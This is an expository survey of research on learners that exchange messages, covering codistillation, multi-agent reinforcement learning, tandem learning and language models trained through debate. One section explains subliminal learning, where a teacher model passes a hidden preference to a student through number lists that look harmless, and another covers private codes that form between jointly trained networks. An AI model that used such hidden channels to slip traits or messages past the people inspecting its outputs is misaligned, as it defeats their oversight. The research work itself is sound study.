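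All these teachers had learned from the same data as their students. When a partner has different data, a constant is a poor substitute for its predictions, as the label-smoothing baselines in Anil and colleagues' web-text experiment showed. Lacaille (2018), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Communication Channels Between Deep Learning Models*, varied the content of the messages. He gave each of ten networks a separate tenth of CIFAR-10 and let them send each other images, each with a target. After 5,000 steps, the networks' average accuracy was 71.1% without exchange. With exchange, it was 72.0% when the target was the sender's internal features, 79.0% with the sender's soft prediction and 81.8% with the true label.

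Images were sent in all three versions, so receiving them was not enough. The gain was larger when the target revealed more about the correct answer, as the information-sharing explanation predicts. Lacaille suggests that true labels worked best because the senders sometimes misclassified their own images. Internal features probably did badly because each network starts from its own random weights, so the same number can represent different things in two networks.

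### A feature that helps only as a target

A message can also improve a learner that never gets to consult it. Caruana and de Sa (1996), in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, showed this by giving networks the same extra number in two different roles. The main task was to predict

$$F_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(A+B)}}$$

where A and B lie between −5 and 5. The network received A and B only as ten-digit binary codes, which it had to learn to decode. The extra feature, F₂, was the same function of A − B. Each network had 50 training examples, and the errors are averages over 50 trials.

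| Role of F₂ | Error on new cases |
|---|---|
| Not used | 0.0648 |
| Extra input | 0.0647 |
| Extra output to predict | 0.0631 |

Using F₂ as an output reduced the error by 2.6% (p = 0.013), even though the network did not receive F₂ during testing. There was no significant difference when F₂ was an input, although the network then had its value for every new case.

A + B and A − B are uncorrelated, so F₂ alone is almost useless for predicting F₁. Combined with A, it is informative, because A + B = 2A − (A − B). But the network must first decode A, and a network that can do so can learn to decode B in the same way. Predicting F₂, however, forces the network's internal units to decode both numbers, which the main task also requires.

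The two networks had the same F₂ values for the same 50 examples, but only one benefited, because the values changed which internal features it learned. This benefit still counts as information sharing, since the F₂ values are additional labels (a case of data amplification), but they helped by giving the learner a better inductive bias. In codistillation, a partner's predictions play the same role as F₂ did in the third network. The learner trains to reproduce them and then works without them.

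Caruana and de Sa also supplied noisy copies of A and B, either as extra inputs or as extra outputs. With little noise, the copies worked best as inputs, because the network could skip the decoding. With more noise, the extra inputs made the network perform worse than it did without them. In a small sample, the network came to rely on these inputs, so it passed their noise on to its answers and had less need to learn the codes. As outputs, the noisy copies never did harm, because the network smoothed out the noise while learning to predict them.

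### Traits hidden in numbers

So far it has been clear what each message was about. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where reading the messages reveals almost nothing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves an animal, such as cats.
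2. Have it continue thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

Although the student trained only on numbers, it often names the animal the teacher was instructed to love. The signal appears to be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token was with the instruction than without it. When the teacher was instructed to love owls, five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference.

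In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) scrambled the numbers to find out what passed the teacher's preference to students. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then replaced every number in a neutral model's lists with a random draw at those frequencies. The new numbers had no connection to the prompt or to each other. Students trained on these lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference in three versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 5% to 36% in four versions of a larger model, OLMo-1B. Earlier studies used similar scrambles with models trained to follow instructions and found that most of the effect disappeared.

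Scrambling the order of a message can leave much of its content in place. Students trained on the teacher's numbers in random order acquired a new preference, but control students trained on a neutral model's numbers did not, so the frequencies of the teacher's numbers must have carried it. A researcher who assumed that numbers in random order carry no information would have wrongly concluded that the preference had nothing to do with the teacher.

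The trait can also pass to a student that writes its own training text. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student continued ordinary documents, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The researchers removed texts that mentioned the animal, but the student still acquired the teacher's preference for it. When they compared the student with the teacher on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names, the transfer fell sharply but did not stop.

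### Why a shared starting model helps

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the number lists worked when teacher and student were built from the same model, and the researchers gave a theoretical reason. For small changes, it takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how each output on the training inputs responds to each weight. On those inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

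$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. With different starting weights the argument fails, because the same change Δ would do something else in the student.

A shared start therefore helps, but Tang and colleagues found that it isn't strictly necessary. They varied what teacher and student had in common and counted the students that favored the animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the typical increase in the animal's probability among only those students.

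| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row exceeds what chance would produce, but transfer between different models is usually weak.

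### Regularization can amplify the transfer

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, published in November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues found that regularization amplifies the transfer of hidden traits, even though it limits how much training changes a model. They mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and learns a correction to them. The rank sets how complex the correction can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank-1 correction has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

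Students were trained on 25,800 number sequences produced by a cat-loving teacher. A student that could adjust all its weights named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, while a student limited to a rank-1 correction did so 87% of the time. Penalizing large weights also strengthened the preference. With 10,000 sequences, students with a rank-256 correction barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but with a well-tuned penalty they acquired it about as strongly as unpenalized rank-8 students, or more so.

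More data also strengthened the transfer. With 500,000 different sequences, even students that adjusted all their weights strongly acquired the preference. Repeating the same sequences was much less effective. At higher ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 sequences produced less transfer than two passes through 25,800.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the preference is a simple change that helps to fit all the sequences at once. A student with enough freedom can memorize a small set of sequences one by one, but a constrained student has to find what they have in common. Regularization helps a bird classifier in the same way, except that here the general rule includes a preference for cats. An effect that grows with regularization may therefore come entirely from the partner's information, and information and regularization can multiply each other's effects instead of adding up.

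These results also correct an earlier one. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at a middle LoRA rank and vanished when students adjusted all their weights, and concluded that transfer was an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak using a single learning rate for every rank, but it disappeared when they tuned the learning rate for each rank. They chose the rate that produced the strongest preference, so their figures show how much transfer is possible, not how much a typical training run would produce.

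Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that measured transfer can depend on whether students are tested with the instruction used in training. They trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a standard opening instruction that named the model as ChatGPT. When tested with that instruction, students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers. Without it, they did so in 13.0%, compared with 8.9% before training. A study that tested only without the instruction would have concluded that the numbers transferred almost none of the teacher's preference for wolves.

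### Private codes

Two copies of one model share an encoding from the start, and learners that train together can also develop one. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) studied a teacher network that chose examples of a concept and a student network that had to guess the concept. If both adapt to each other throughout training, they can succeed with any consistent code. The teacher could use a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog", as long as the student learned to read it that way.

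To prevent this, Milli and colleagues trained the two networks separately. They first trained the student on random examples of each concept, then froze it and trained the teacher to choose examples for it. A frozen student can't learn a new code, so the teacher has to choose examples that illustrate the concept.

In one task, the concepts were properties of simple shapes. A good way to teach "red" is to show a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, because they share only their color. The separately trained teacher chose such pairs 87% of the time. Random choice produced them 36% of the time, and the jointly trained teacher never did. In another task, the student had to locate a rectangle from two points and succeeded under both kinds of training, but only the separately trained teacher placed the points near opposite corners. Training the student on random examples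 first and then letting both networks adapt did not help, so the code can emerge even after the student has learned the ordinary meaning of the examples.

The separately trained teacher's examples also helped people somewhat. Volunteers who saw its pairs of shapes classified 76% of new shapes correctly, compared with 71% for those who saw random pairs. Milli and colleagues did not test the jointly trained teacher's examples on people.

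To test whether the messages in a codistilled pair mean anything outside the pair, a researcher can record one partner's messages and use them to train a new learner that has never interacted with either partner. If the new learner benefits about as much as the original partner did, the messages do have meaning outside the pair. If only the original partner benefits, the two have probably developed a private code. The new learner should start from different weights than the sender, since messages between learners with the same starting weights can carry content that other learners would miss. Soft predictions leave less room for a private code than freely chosen examples do, because they refer to named categories and training on the labels keeps correcting them.

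### Interpreting the result

If scrambling the messages makes no difference, the learner did not need what the scramble destroyed. The messages may still have carried useful information, because the scramble may have left the part that mattered intact, as it did with the number frequencies. The result also doesn't establish that the interaction improved the learner's inductive bias, since the gain may come from extra computation or from a smoothing effect that uniform targets could produce without training a partner.

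If scrambling the messages reduces the gain, their content mattered, provided that the scrambled messages did no harm themselves. Comparison with a learner trained without messages shows whether they did. But content can matter without adding new information. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, most of the gain depended on the probabilities the teacher gave to wrong answers, although the teacher had trained only on the same photographs as the student. The multi-view account describes one way this can happen.

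A researcher has to combine scrambling with the same-data control to separate new information from content of that kind. In the museum example, a solo classifier reached 80%, a pair trained on the same half of the photographs 82%, and a pair trained on different halves 86%. Suppose both pairs reach 81% when their messages are scrambled. Then, of the six points that the different-halves pair gained over the solo classifier, one comes from the exchange regardless of what the messages contain, one from content that the partner drew from the same photographs, and four from photographs the learner had not seen. The split is approximate, because a better-regularized classifier may also learn more from its partner's messages.

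## What happens when learners collect their own experience?

The museum chose the photographs for its bird classifiers, so an engineer could give both classifiers the same ones. But a reinforcement learner has to collect its data by acting. A program that learns a video game this way observes the state of the game, takes an action, receives a reward such as points, and repeats this millions of times. It uses this experience to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earn as much reward as possible over time.

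A learner's behavior determines what it sees. A player that always turns left at the first junction never finds out what lies to the right. If a partner's influence makes it turn right once, all its later data may change, even if the partner has never gone right either. The same-data control requires holding the data fixed, so a researcher must stop at least one learner from choosing its own actions, and that alone can ruin that learner's performance.

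Most of the experiments below use Q-learning. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When the action produces reward r and leads to state s′, the learner makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\beta\big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here β sets the size of the update, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. If there are few states, it can store every estimate in a table. A video game has too many states for that, so a neural network computes the estimates, and each update also changes the estimates for similar states.

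### Hunters that share what they know

Whitehead (1991) calculated how much faster a group should learn if its members can use each other's experience. In tasks with a single rewarded goal, a Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero has no basis for choosing between actions until it first reaches the goal, so it moves at random. If random actions lead away from the goal more often than toward it, the expected search time grows at least exponentially with the distance from the goal to the farthest state. Whitehead proved that when n such learners watch each other and treat what they see as their own experience, the expected learning time falls in proportion to 1/n until it reaches the minimum possible.

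Suppose each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the goal. A solo learner then needs 10,000 steps on average. Ten learners together have about a 1 in 1,000 chance each time they all take a step, so they need about 1,000 steps each, which is still about 10,000 in total. The group finishes sooner only because it collects experience faster, as the information-sharing explanation predicts. Whitehead assumed that every learner sees the others' states, actions and rewards without error, so real groups may gain less.

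Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested several kinds of exchange in a simulation. Two hunters moved around a small grid and tried to catch prey that moved at random. Each hunter could see only a limited distance, and its table held estimates for every relative position of the nearest prey. In one set of experiments, the hunters shared policies or episodes in three ways:

- Both hunters used and updated a single policy.
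- Each hunter kept its own policy, but they averaged the two every 10, 50 or 200 steps.
- After a catch, the successful hunter sent its partner the whole episode, meaning the sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the partner replayed it to update its own policy.

Hunters using any of the three methods learned faster than independent hunters, but all the hunters ended up equally good. Tan found no conclusive evidence that one method was better than the others, although episodes from an expert hunter helped more than episodes from a peer. Extra experience should speed up learning without changing final performance, but so could a better inductive bias, since both matter less as a learner's own data grows. Comparing the sharing hunters with a hunter that had taken twice as many steps alone would distinguish the two explanations.

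Sharing sensations had different effects, which depended on how far the hunters could see. A hunter that saw no prey could use its partner's sighting. When the hunters could see far enough, those that shared sightings caught prey in fewer steps, even after learning had finished. At the shortest range, sharing worsened performance during training and left final performance unchanged. Tan's explanation is that a short-sighted partner could not stay near the prey long enough for the other hunter to learn to catch up.

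The advantage was larger when catching prey required two hunters. An independent hunter could not tell whether its partner was near enough to help, however much it practiced. Hunters that could see each other started slowly, because they had many more situations to learn about, but eventually did much better. Hunters that also shared sightings did better still. Like Alice and Bob's gain from exchanging predictions, this gain depends on messages that continue after training.

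Linking learners more closely can also fail in a simple environment. Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, compared independent with centralized learning in a predator–prey grid where the agents had limited speed and stamina. Centralized learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse, even though the agents could see the whole grid and stored their estimates exactly.

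### Tandem learning

A table entry becomes more accurate no matter which learner's experience updates it, but how well a neural network learns depends much more on who collected the experience. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested this with a design inspired by a 1963 experiment on kittens. Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled the movements of two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went, and only the kitten in control developed normal vision.

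The version for neural networks, called tandem learning, works like this:

1. Give two networks of the same design different random starting weights.
2. Let one of them, the active network, choose every action in a video game.
3. Train both networks on identical batches of the resulting experience, in identical order.
4. At regular intervals, let each network play alone and record its score.

Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive network usually failed to learn adequately from the same experience that the active network had learned from. This happened across 57 Atari games, in several simpler tasks, and with another type of learner. Halfway through training on the Atari games, the two networks disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some rewards.

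The training targets were one possible cause of the passive network's failure. A Q-learner's target includes its own estimate for the next state, so an early error can lead to later ones. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the passive network's targets with the active network's, so that both networks had the same inputs and targets throughout. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive network still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Errors in the targets therefore made the problem worse but were not its main cause.

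Next they varied which actions the data covered. When the active network took random actions more often, the passive network's score rose relative to the active one's. Making the game itself random, by sometimes repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference. This fits the coverage explanation, because repeating an action provides no data about untried ones. Giving the passive network a larger store of past experience helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline.

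The forked version of the experiment removed even the difference in starting weights. After training one network for a while, the researchers made an exact copy. They froze the original and trained the copy on the experience the original produced as it kept playing. Although the copy started as a competent player and its data came from a policy identical to its own at the start, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When they instead trained the copy on a frozen store of past experience from many successive policies, performance fell more slowly but still collapsed.

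Ostrovski and colleagues also trained forked copies only to predict the rewards that the original's behavior would earn. The copies predicted these well for actions the original usually took, but their estimates for unusual actions were sometimes much too high. A player that chose actions by these estimates did very badly. Training passive networks longer on the same data made them worse, so insufficient training was not the cause either.

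### Why equal data does not mean equal learning

Suppose a game state allows four actions. The active network takes its highest-rated action except on 1% of visits, when it picks one of the four at random. Each of the other three actions therefore appears on 0.25% of visits. If the passive network wrongly rates one of those three highest, its training data will contain little evidence against that action. But when the passive network plays for itself by the same rule, it will take that action on 99.25% of visits, about 400 times as often as the action appeared in training.

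An active network with the same wrong estimate would have taken the bad action repeatedly, received poor rewards and corrected the estimate. Each learner's behavior produces evidence about its own mistakes, and two learners with different starting weights make different mistakes. Even 25 visits might be enough to correct a table entry, but in a network the other 9,975 visits also change the estimate for the rare action and can push it back up.

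Supervised learners such as the bird classifiers avoid this problem because the museum's new photographs do not depend on what the classifiers predict. A reinforcement learner's policy affects which situations it encounters when tested, so two learners trained on identical data can still face different distribution shifts when they play.

A passive learner does much better when some of its training data comes from its own play. Ostrovski and colleagues let both networks play and trained the second on a mixture of their experience. Drawing 10% to 20% of the mixture from the second network's own play substantially reduced the performance gap between the two, and drawing half eliminated it. Part of the benefit may come from wider coverage, since the second network's play added experience that the original setup lacked. The researchers nevertheless suggest that interaction acts as a regularizer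 by keeping the network from exploiting gaps in a fixed dataset. This would mean that a learner can become more robust by interacting with the environment, without a partner.

The form of the exchange also matters. When the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's estimates instead of learning from rewards, the gap shrank greatly and closed in some games. An estimate for every action can correct mistakes about actions that the active network rarely took. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) supports the importance of a learner's own experience in a related setting, where a student imitates an already trained teacher. In its experiments, students recovered the teacher's full performance in about a third as many steps when they practiced on states from their own play rather than the teacher's. Practicing on their own states gives students the teacher's guidance in the situations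 they actually reach.

### When sharing experience makes each learner worse

Tandem learning is an extreme case, because one learner collects no experience. A common way to explore a game is to train a group of learners whose members take turns playing and all learn from the group's combined experience. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) compared groups of ten with a solo learner on 55 Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. The solo learner collected as much experience as the whole group and had a network the same size as each member's.

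Individual members did worse than the solo learner in most of the Atari games and three of the four robot tasks. Having the ten members vote on each action, or average their actions in the robot tasks, often made up for this loss. Earlier studies had usually reported only the combined result, and some had credited the group's success to better exploration. In most of the games where the voting group beat the solo learner, its individual members did significantly worse than the solo learner, so most of the benefit in those games came from voting.

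To find the cause, Lin and colleagues treated the solo learner as a group of ten identical members, each of which collects a tenth of the data. Replacing one of the ten with a different learner gives a tandem pair in which the second learner collects 10% of the experience and trains on all of it. This second learner did much worse than its partner, and the gap was about as large as the one between ordinary group members and the solo learner. The two gaps were also correlated across games. Difficulty learning from other players' experience was therefore enough to explain the group members' poor results.

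The diversity of the data seems to have helped. Members of a group of ten different learners outperformed the second learner in the tandem pair, although they probably had even more trouble learning from others' experience. Lin and colleagues think this is probably because ten different learners explored more of each game. In most games, however, sharing did more harm than good.

The harm to individual members proved difficult to reduce. Making the members more alike improved each one but also reduced the benefit of voting. A larger store of experience helped in two robot tasks but did not consistently help in the Atari games tested. Lin and colleagues also had each member draw at least half of its training examples from its own play, which did not help. This seems to conflict with the result from tandem learning, where an equal mixture eliminated the gap. But each group member collected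 only a tenth of the total experience, and training on that tenth more often does not give the member new evidence about its mistakes.

Their most successful remedy gave each group member additional outputs that learned to predict the other members' reward estimates. These outputs did not choose actions, but training them changed the network's internal features. The method resembles the experiment in which a network learned more when an extra number was a target to predict than when it was an input. In Humanoid, where the learner controls a simulated human body, the gap between a solo learner and a group member shrank from about 3,000 points to about 500. Combined with voting or averaging, the method gave the best performance in both sets of tasks.

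This is some of the clearest evidence for a robustness effect among reinforcement learners. Every member already had access to all the group's experience, so the extra targets added no new experience. Adding a similar number of weights without the extra targets had almost no effect. In preliminary tests, having each network predict its own future rewards over ten different time spans did not clearly help either, which suggests that the partners' estimates mattered, not just having an extra task. The method still changes how members play, so part of the gain may come from better experience later in training.

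### When sharing experience helps

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, obtained much better results from sharing. They studied tasks in which several agents act in the same world at once, such as robots that deliver shelves in a warehouse. Each agent has its own policy and updates it with everyone's latest experience. Agent i minimizes

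$$L_i+\lambda\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{\pi_i(a_k\mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k\mid o_k)}\,L_{i,k}$$

where L_i is its loss on its own experience and L_{i,k} is its loss on agent k's. The fraction compares how likely agents i and k were to take action a_k after observation o_k. If agent k took an action with probability 0.4 that agent i would have taken with probability 0.2, agent i gives that experience half the usual weight. The researchers set λ to 1, and setting it to 0 would make the agents independent.

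They compared this method with independent agents and with a group that used a single shared policy. The shared policy also learned from all the agents' experience, so this comparison tests whether more data alone explains the gain. The results below are averages over five runs.

| Task and measure | Independent | One shared policy | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prey, three agents, reward | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
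| Foraging on a large grid, share of food collected | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Cooperative foraging, share of food collected | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Smaller warehouse, four robots, deliveries | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Larger warehouse, four robots, deliveries | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

In the warehouses, agents that shared experience began to improve after roughly 1/N as many steps as independent agents, where N is the number of agents. This matches Whitehead's prediction for extra experience. The methods did not differ significantly in the easiest foraging task. In simulated battles, agents did not learn to win with any of the three methods, and those that shared experience mostly learned to run away.

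The amount of data does not easily explain the higher final scores, since the shared policy had access to just as much. But a single policy also limits how well agents can divide up work, so losing to separate policies does not show that it had a worse inductive bias. Christianos and colleagues suggest that the gain also comes from robots learning at a similar pace. When independent robots learn at different speeds, the first to succeed makes most of the deliveries and leaves the others few chances to learn. Sharing experience keeps the robots at similar levels, so each has better teammates to practice with. Neither of the two explanations fully covers this effect, and testing each robot with new partners would help show how much of the gain depends on familiar ones.

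The agents' similarity may also explain why sharing did not hurt them the way it hurt the groups of ten. Most of the weights in the formula stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so a partner's experience was close to what the learner might have collected itself. The agents also used fresh experience, while the Atari groups stored theirs for a long time. Sharing helped less when Christianos and colleagues applied it to a Q-learning method that reuses stored experience. Reweighting alone could not have prevented the harm, because it cannot supply evidence about actions no partner took.

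### Learning from a partner's policy

Two learners can also give each other advice about which actions to take. In *Dual Policy Distillation* (2020), Lai, Zha and colleagues trained two policies in separate copies of the same environment. Each policy learned from its own rewards and also imitated its partner, mainly in states where the partner seemed to do better. The amount of imitation in state s was proportional to

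$$e^{\alpha\,(V_{\text{partner}}(s)-V_{\text{own}}(s))}$$

where V is the total reward that a policy expects to earn from that state on, and α sets how strongly the difference matters.

The method is based on a proof about a hybrid policy that follows whichever partner's policy has the higher expected reward from the current state. Suppose policy A is better in state 1. The hybrid follows A for one step and arrives in state 2. If B is better from there, switching to B raises the expected reward above what A would have earned. The same argument applies at every later step, so the hybrid is at least as good as either policy from every state. It is strictly better if each policy is better in some states that the hybrid visits.

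The proof requires the true values of V, but the learners have only estimates. In preliminary tests, Lai and colleagues found that strict switching misclassified many states and led to worse performance, so they used the gradual weighting. The proof also does not explain why one policy does better in a given state. That policy may have had more experience there, in which case imitating it shares information.

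The comparison with solo learners controls for total experience. In one set of tests, each partner took 10 million steps, while a solo learner took 20 million. The partners' average reward was 1.6% to 4.4% higher across four simulated robot tasks. The evidence for this gain is weak, because each method had only five runs and most of the differences were smaller than the reported variation. The best rewards improved more, by about 9% to 11% in three tasks and 58% in the fourth, but the solo learner's best reward there varied enormously between runs. The partners at least kept up with the solo learner on half the steps each, so exchange made up for the experience that each partner had not collected itself. *Online Policy Distillation with Decision-Attention* (2024) extends this kind of exchange to three policies, which also learn from one another's internal features.

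### Controls for learners that act

These studies hold different quantities equal, which explains much of the apparent conflict between them. In the table, T is the number of steps the comparison learner collects.

| Study | A learner in the exchange collects | It learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, shared episodes | T | Up to 2T | Faster learning, same final level |
| Christianos and colleagues, N agents | T | N × T | Faster learning, higher final level on harder tasks |
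| Lai and colleagues | T/2 | T/2, plus imitation in the partner's states | Slightly higher average reward |
| Lin and colleagues, ten members | T/10 | T | Usually worse |
| Ostrovski and colleagues, passive network | None | T | Usually fails |

A study should therefore compare a group member with two solo learners, one that takes as many steps as the member did and one that takes as many as the whole group. If the member beats the first, having a partner helped, but the partner's experience could be the entire reason. If the member beats the second, the amount of experience can't explain the gain, but its quality still could, because a partner may have explored places that the solo learner never reached.

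The second comparison can also hide a real benefit of training together. In ordinary supervised learning, a solo learner with the pooled data has everything the group had. In reinforcement learning, the solo learner has the same amount of experience as the group, but all of it comes from its own play, which makes it easier to learn from.

Replaying a partner's data addresses part of this problem. A researcher records everything the partner experienced in a joint run and gives each part of the recording to a new learner at the same point in training. The new learner also plays for itself, so it isn't held back by a lack of its own experience. If it improves as much as the original learner did, the partner's experience is enough to explain the gain. If it improves less, the two-way interaction probably contributed something. In the warehouse, the new learner would still need other robots to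 work with, matched in skill to the original teammates.

The share of experience that learners generate themselves should also be the same in every condition, and the researcher should count only new experience, not repeated use of a small amount. Robot engineers sometimes set this share directly. In *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025), a fixed probability determines whether a student or its teacher controls each practice episode from beginning to end. The teacher's episodes reach later stages of the task that the student can't yet complete, and the student's own episodes cover a wider range of situations.

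Suppose that two programs learn a racing game together for a million steps each, and each then scores 720 points. A solo learner scores 500 after a million steps and 700 after two million. A new learner that trains on a million steps of its own and a recording of the partner's million scores 640. Comparing the pair with the two-million-step learner suggests that exchange adds only 20 points. The learner with the recording provides a more useful comparison, because it lets us divide the pair's 220-point gain over the million-step solo learner into 140 points that came from the partner's experience and 80 that depended on something else in the live exchange.

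Those 80 points might reflect a better inductive bias, but the partner's advice might also have led the learner to more useful experience of its own. The researcher could record that experience too and train another learner on it without advice. That learner would be passive, so a low score could be due to the tandem effect alone.

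## Do language models trained together gain from exchange or from extra computation?

Language models trained in groups also produce much of their own training data. Typically, several models, often copies of one model, answer the same question and may then criticize one another's answers. A vote or an automatic checker picks the answers that seem right, and training makes each model more likely to give similar answers.

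A group of language models trained together usually writes much more text than a single model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), groups generated an average of 141,844 tokens per attempt at a task, while single agents generated 59,355. Only ten of the 206 pairs of attempts compared were of similar length. A group may therefore do better because of the extra text, even if its members gain nothing from reading one another's answers.

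### What a solo model can do with eight attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so at least one is correct about 94% of the time. A checker that compares answers with a key, or runs the code the model wrote, can then find a good training example for almost every problem without using another model.

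Now suppose that two such models make four attempts each. A model's own four attempts include a correct one 76% of the time, and adding its partner's four raises this to 94%. Four more attempts of its own would have helped just as much, so the extra attempts alone can explain the gain, without any benefit from exchange.

Without a checker, the group can train on its most common answer, but how often that answer is right depends on whether the wrong answers match. With eight attempts and ties broken at random, it is right 77% of the time if all the wrong answers differ, but only 13% of the time if they are all the same.

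Real attempts are far from independent, because some problems are much harder than others. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026), two models each made five attempts at each of 256 competition mathematics problems. Half of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, all ten would fail on about one problem in 1,000, but all ten failed on 61 of the 256 problems, or 24%. A partner with different abilities might help with such problems even if more attempts do not.

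Extra attempts use computation to find answers that a model rarely gives, but they add no outside information. A checker's verdicts add information about which answers are right, and a partner that is stronger or learned from different text can add information from data the learner has not seen. A fair comparison therefore gives a model trained alone the same number of answers, tokens, verdicts and training updates as the group.

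### Training models on their own debates

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, trained groups of models without an answer key. Their method works like this:

1. Make three "generator" copies and three "critic" copies of one language model.
2. Have each generator answer a question.
3. Give each critic a summary of the other models' answers and have it write a new answer.
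4. Treat the critics' most common answer as correct.
5. Train each generator on those of its own answers that match this result. Train each critic on exchanges in which it reached this result, including some that began with a wrong answer.
6. Repeat with the updated models.

At test time, the trained models debate and vote again. Subramaniam and colleagues applied the method to four base models, using 500 training and 500 test questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table shows their results after one round of training, averaged across the four models.

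| Training and use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, one answer | 39.0% |
| Untrained model, vote among three answers | 40.7% |
| Untrained model, debate | 44.7% |
| One model trained on debate results, one answer | 41.3% |
| One model trained on debate results, debate among its copies | 46.3% |
| Separately trained generators and critics, debate | 49.8% |

The full method gained 10.9 points over a single untrained model. Debate without training accounts for 5.8 of those points, so more than half of the gain came from how the models answered questions rather than from training. Training one model on the debate results added 1.6 points, and training separate models added another 3.5. A trained model that answered alone gained only 2.3 points.

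The comparison with voting is also biased toward debate, because the vote used three answers while the debate used at least six, plus the summaries. The number of answers makes a large difference. One baseline trains a model on its majority answers and then takes a vote among several of its answers. With GPT-3.5, increasing the number of answers from three to five raised this baseline from 53.4% to 59.0%, close to the full method's 60.6% with three generators and three critics. With Phi-3, a smaller model, the same change raised the baseline from 48.6% to 53.2%, still well below the full method's 58.8%.

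*Debate or Vote* (2025) formally separates the effects of debate and voting. The models first answer independently, then see their neighbors' answers and revise their own over several rounds, and a vote usually decides the result. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently. A vote among them is right 64.8% of the time. If each model then adopts one of the three answers at random, its expected accuracy is still 60%. If each adopts the majority answer, all three reach 64.8%, the same as the original vote. Debate can beat that vote only if the models tend to recognize good arguments or if the discussion leads them to a new answer.

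A solo model can also learn more from a checker than from debate. Subramaniam and colleagues compared their method with STaR, which trains one model on its own answers that match an answer key and gives it hints on the questions it got wrong. Across the three base models tested with both methods, STaR averaged 40.9% with one answer per question, while a model trained on debate results averaged 38.8%. STaR used more rounds of training, so the comparison isn't exact, but the answer key supplied information that debate among the copies could not guarantee.

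The best evidence for a robustness effect comes from repeated training. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for the group based on Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for the group based on Mistral, both open models. When Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single model repeatedly, its accuracy stopped improving after one round and then fell, while its answers became more alike. The group had no answer key, so new information about the right answers can't explain the difference. Making the single model's answers more random did not close the gap.

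However, the group contained six sets of weights, and separate training might have kept the models different even if they had never read one another's answers. No baseline trains several models separately on their own majority answers and then has them vote. The comparison therefore supports training several models, but it can't show that they had to interact.

### Sharing checked answers

Groups can also learn from rewards instead of votes. Many recent methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model gives several answers to one question and a checker assigns each a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for answer i is

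$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ is the average reward for that question and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each correct answer gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

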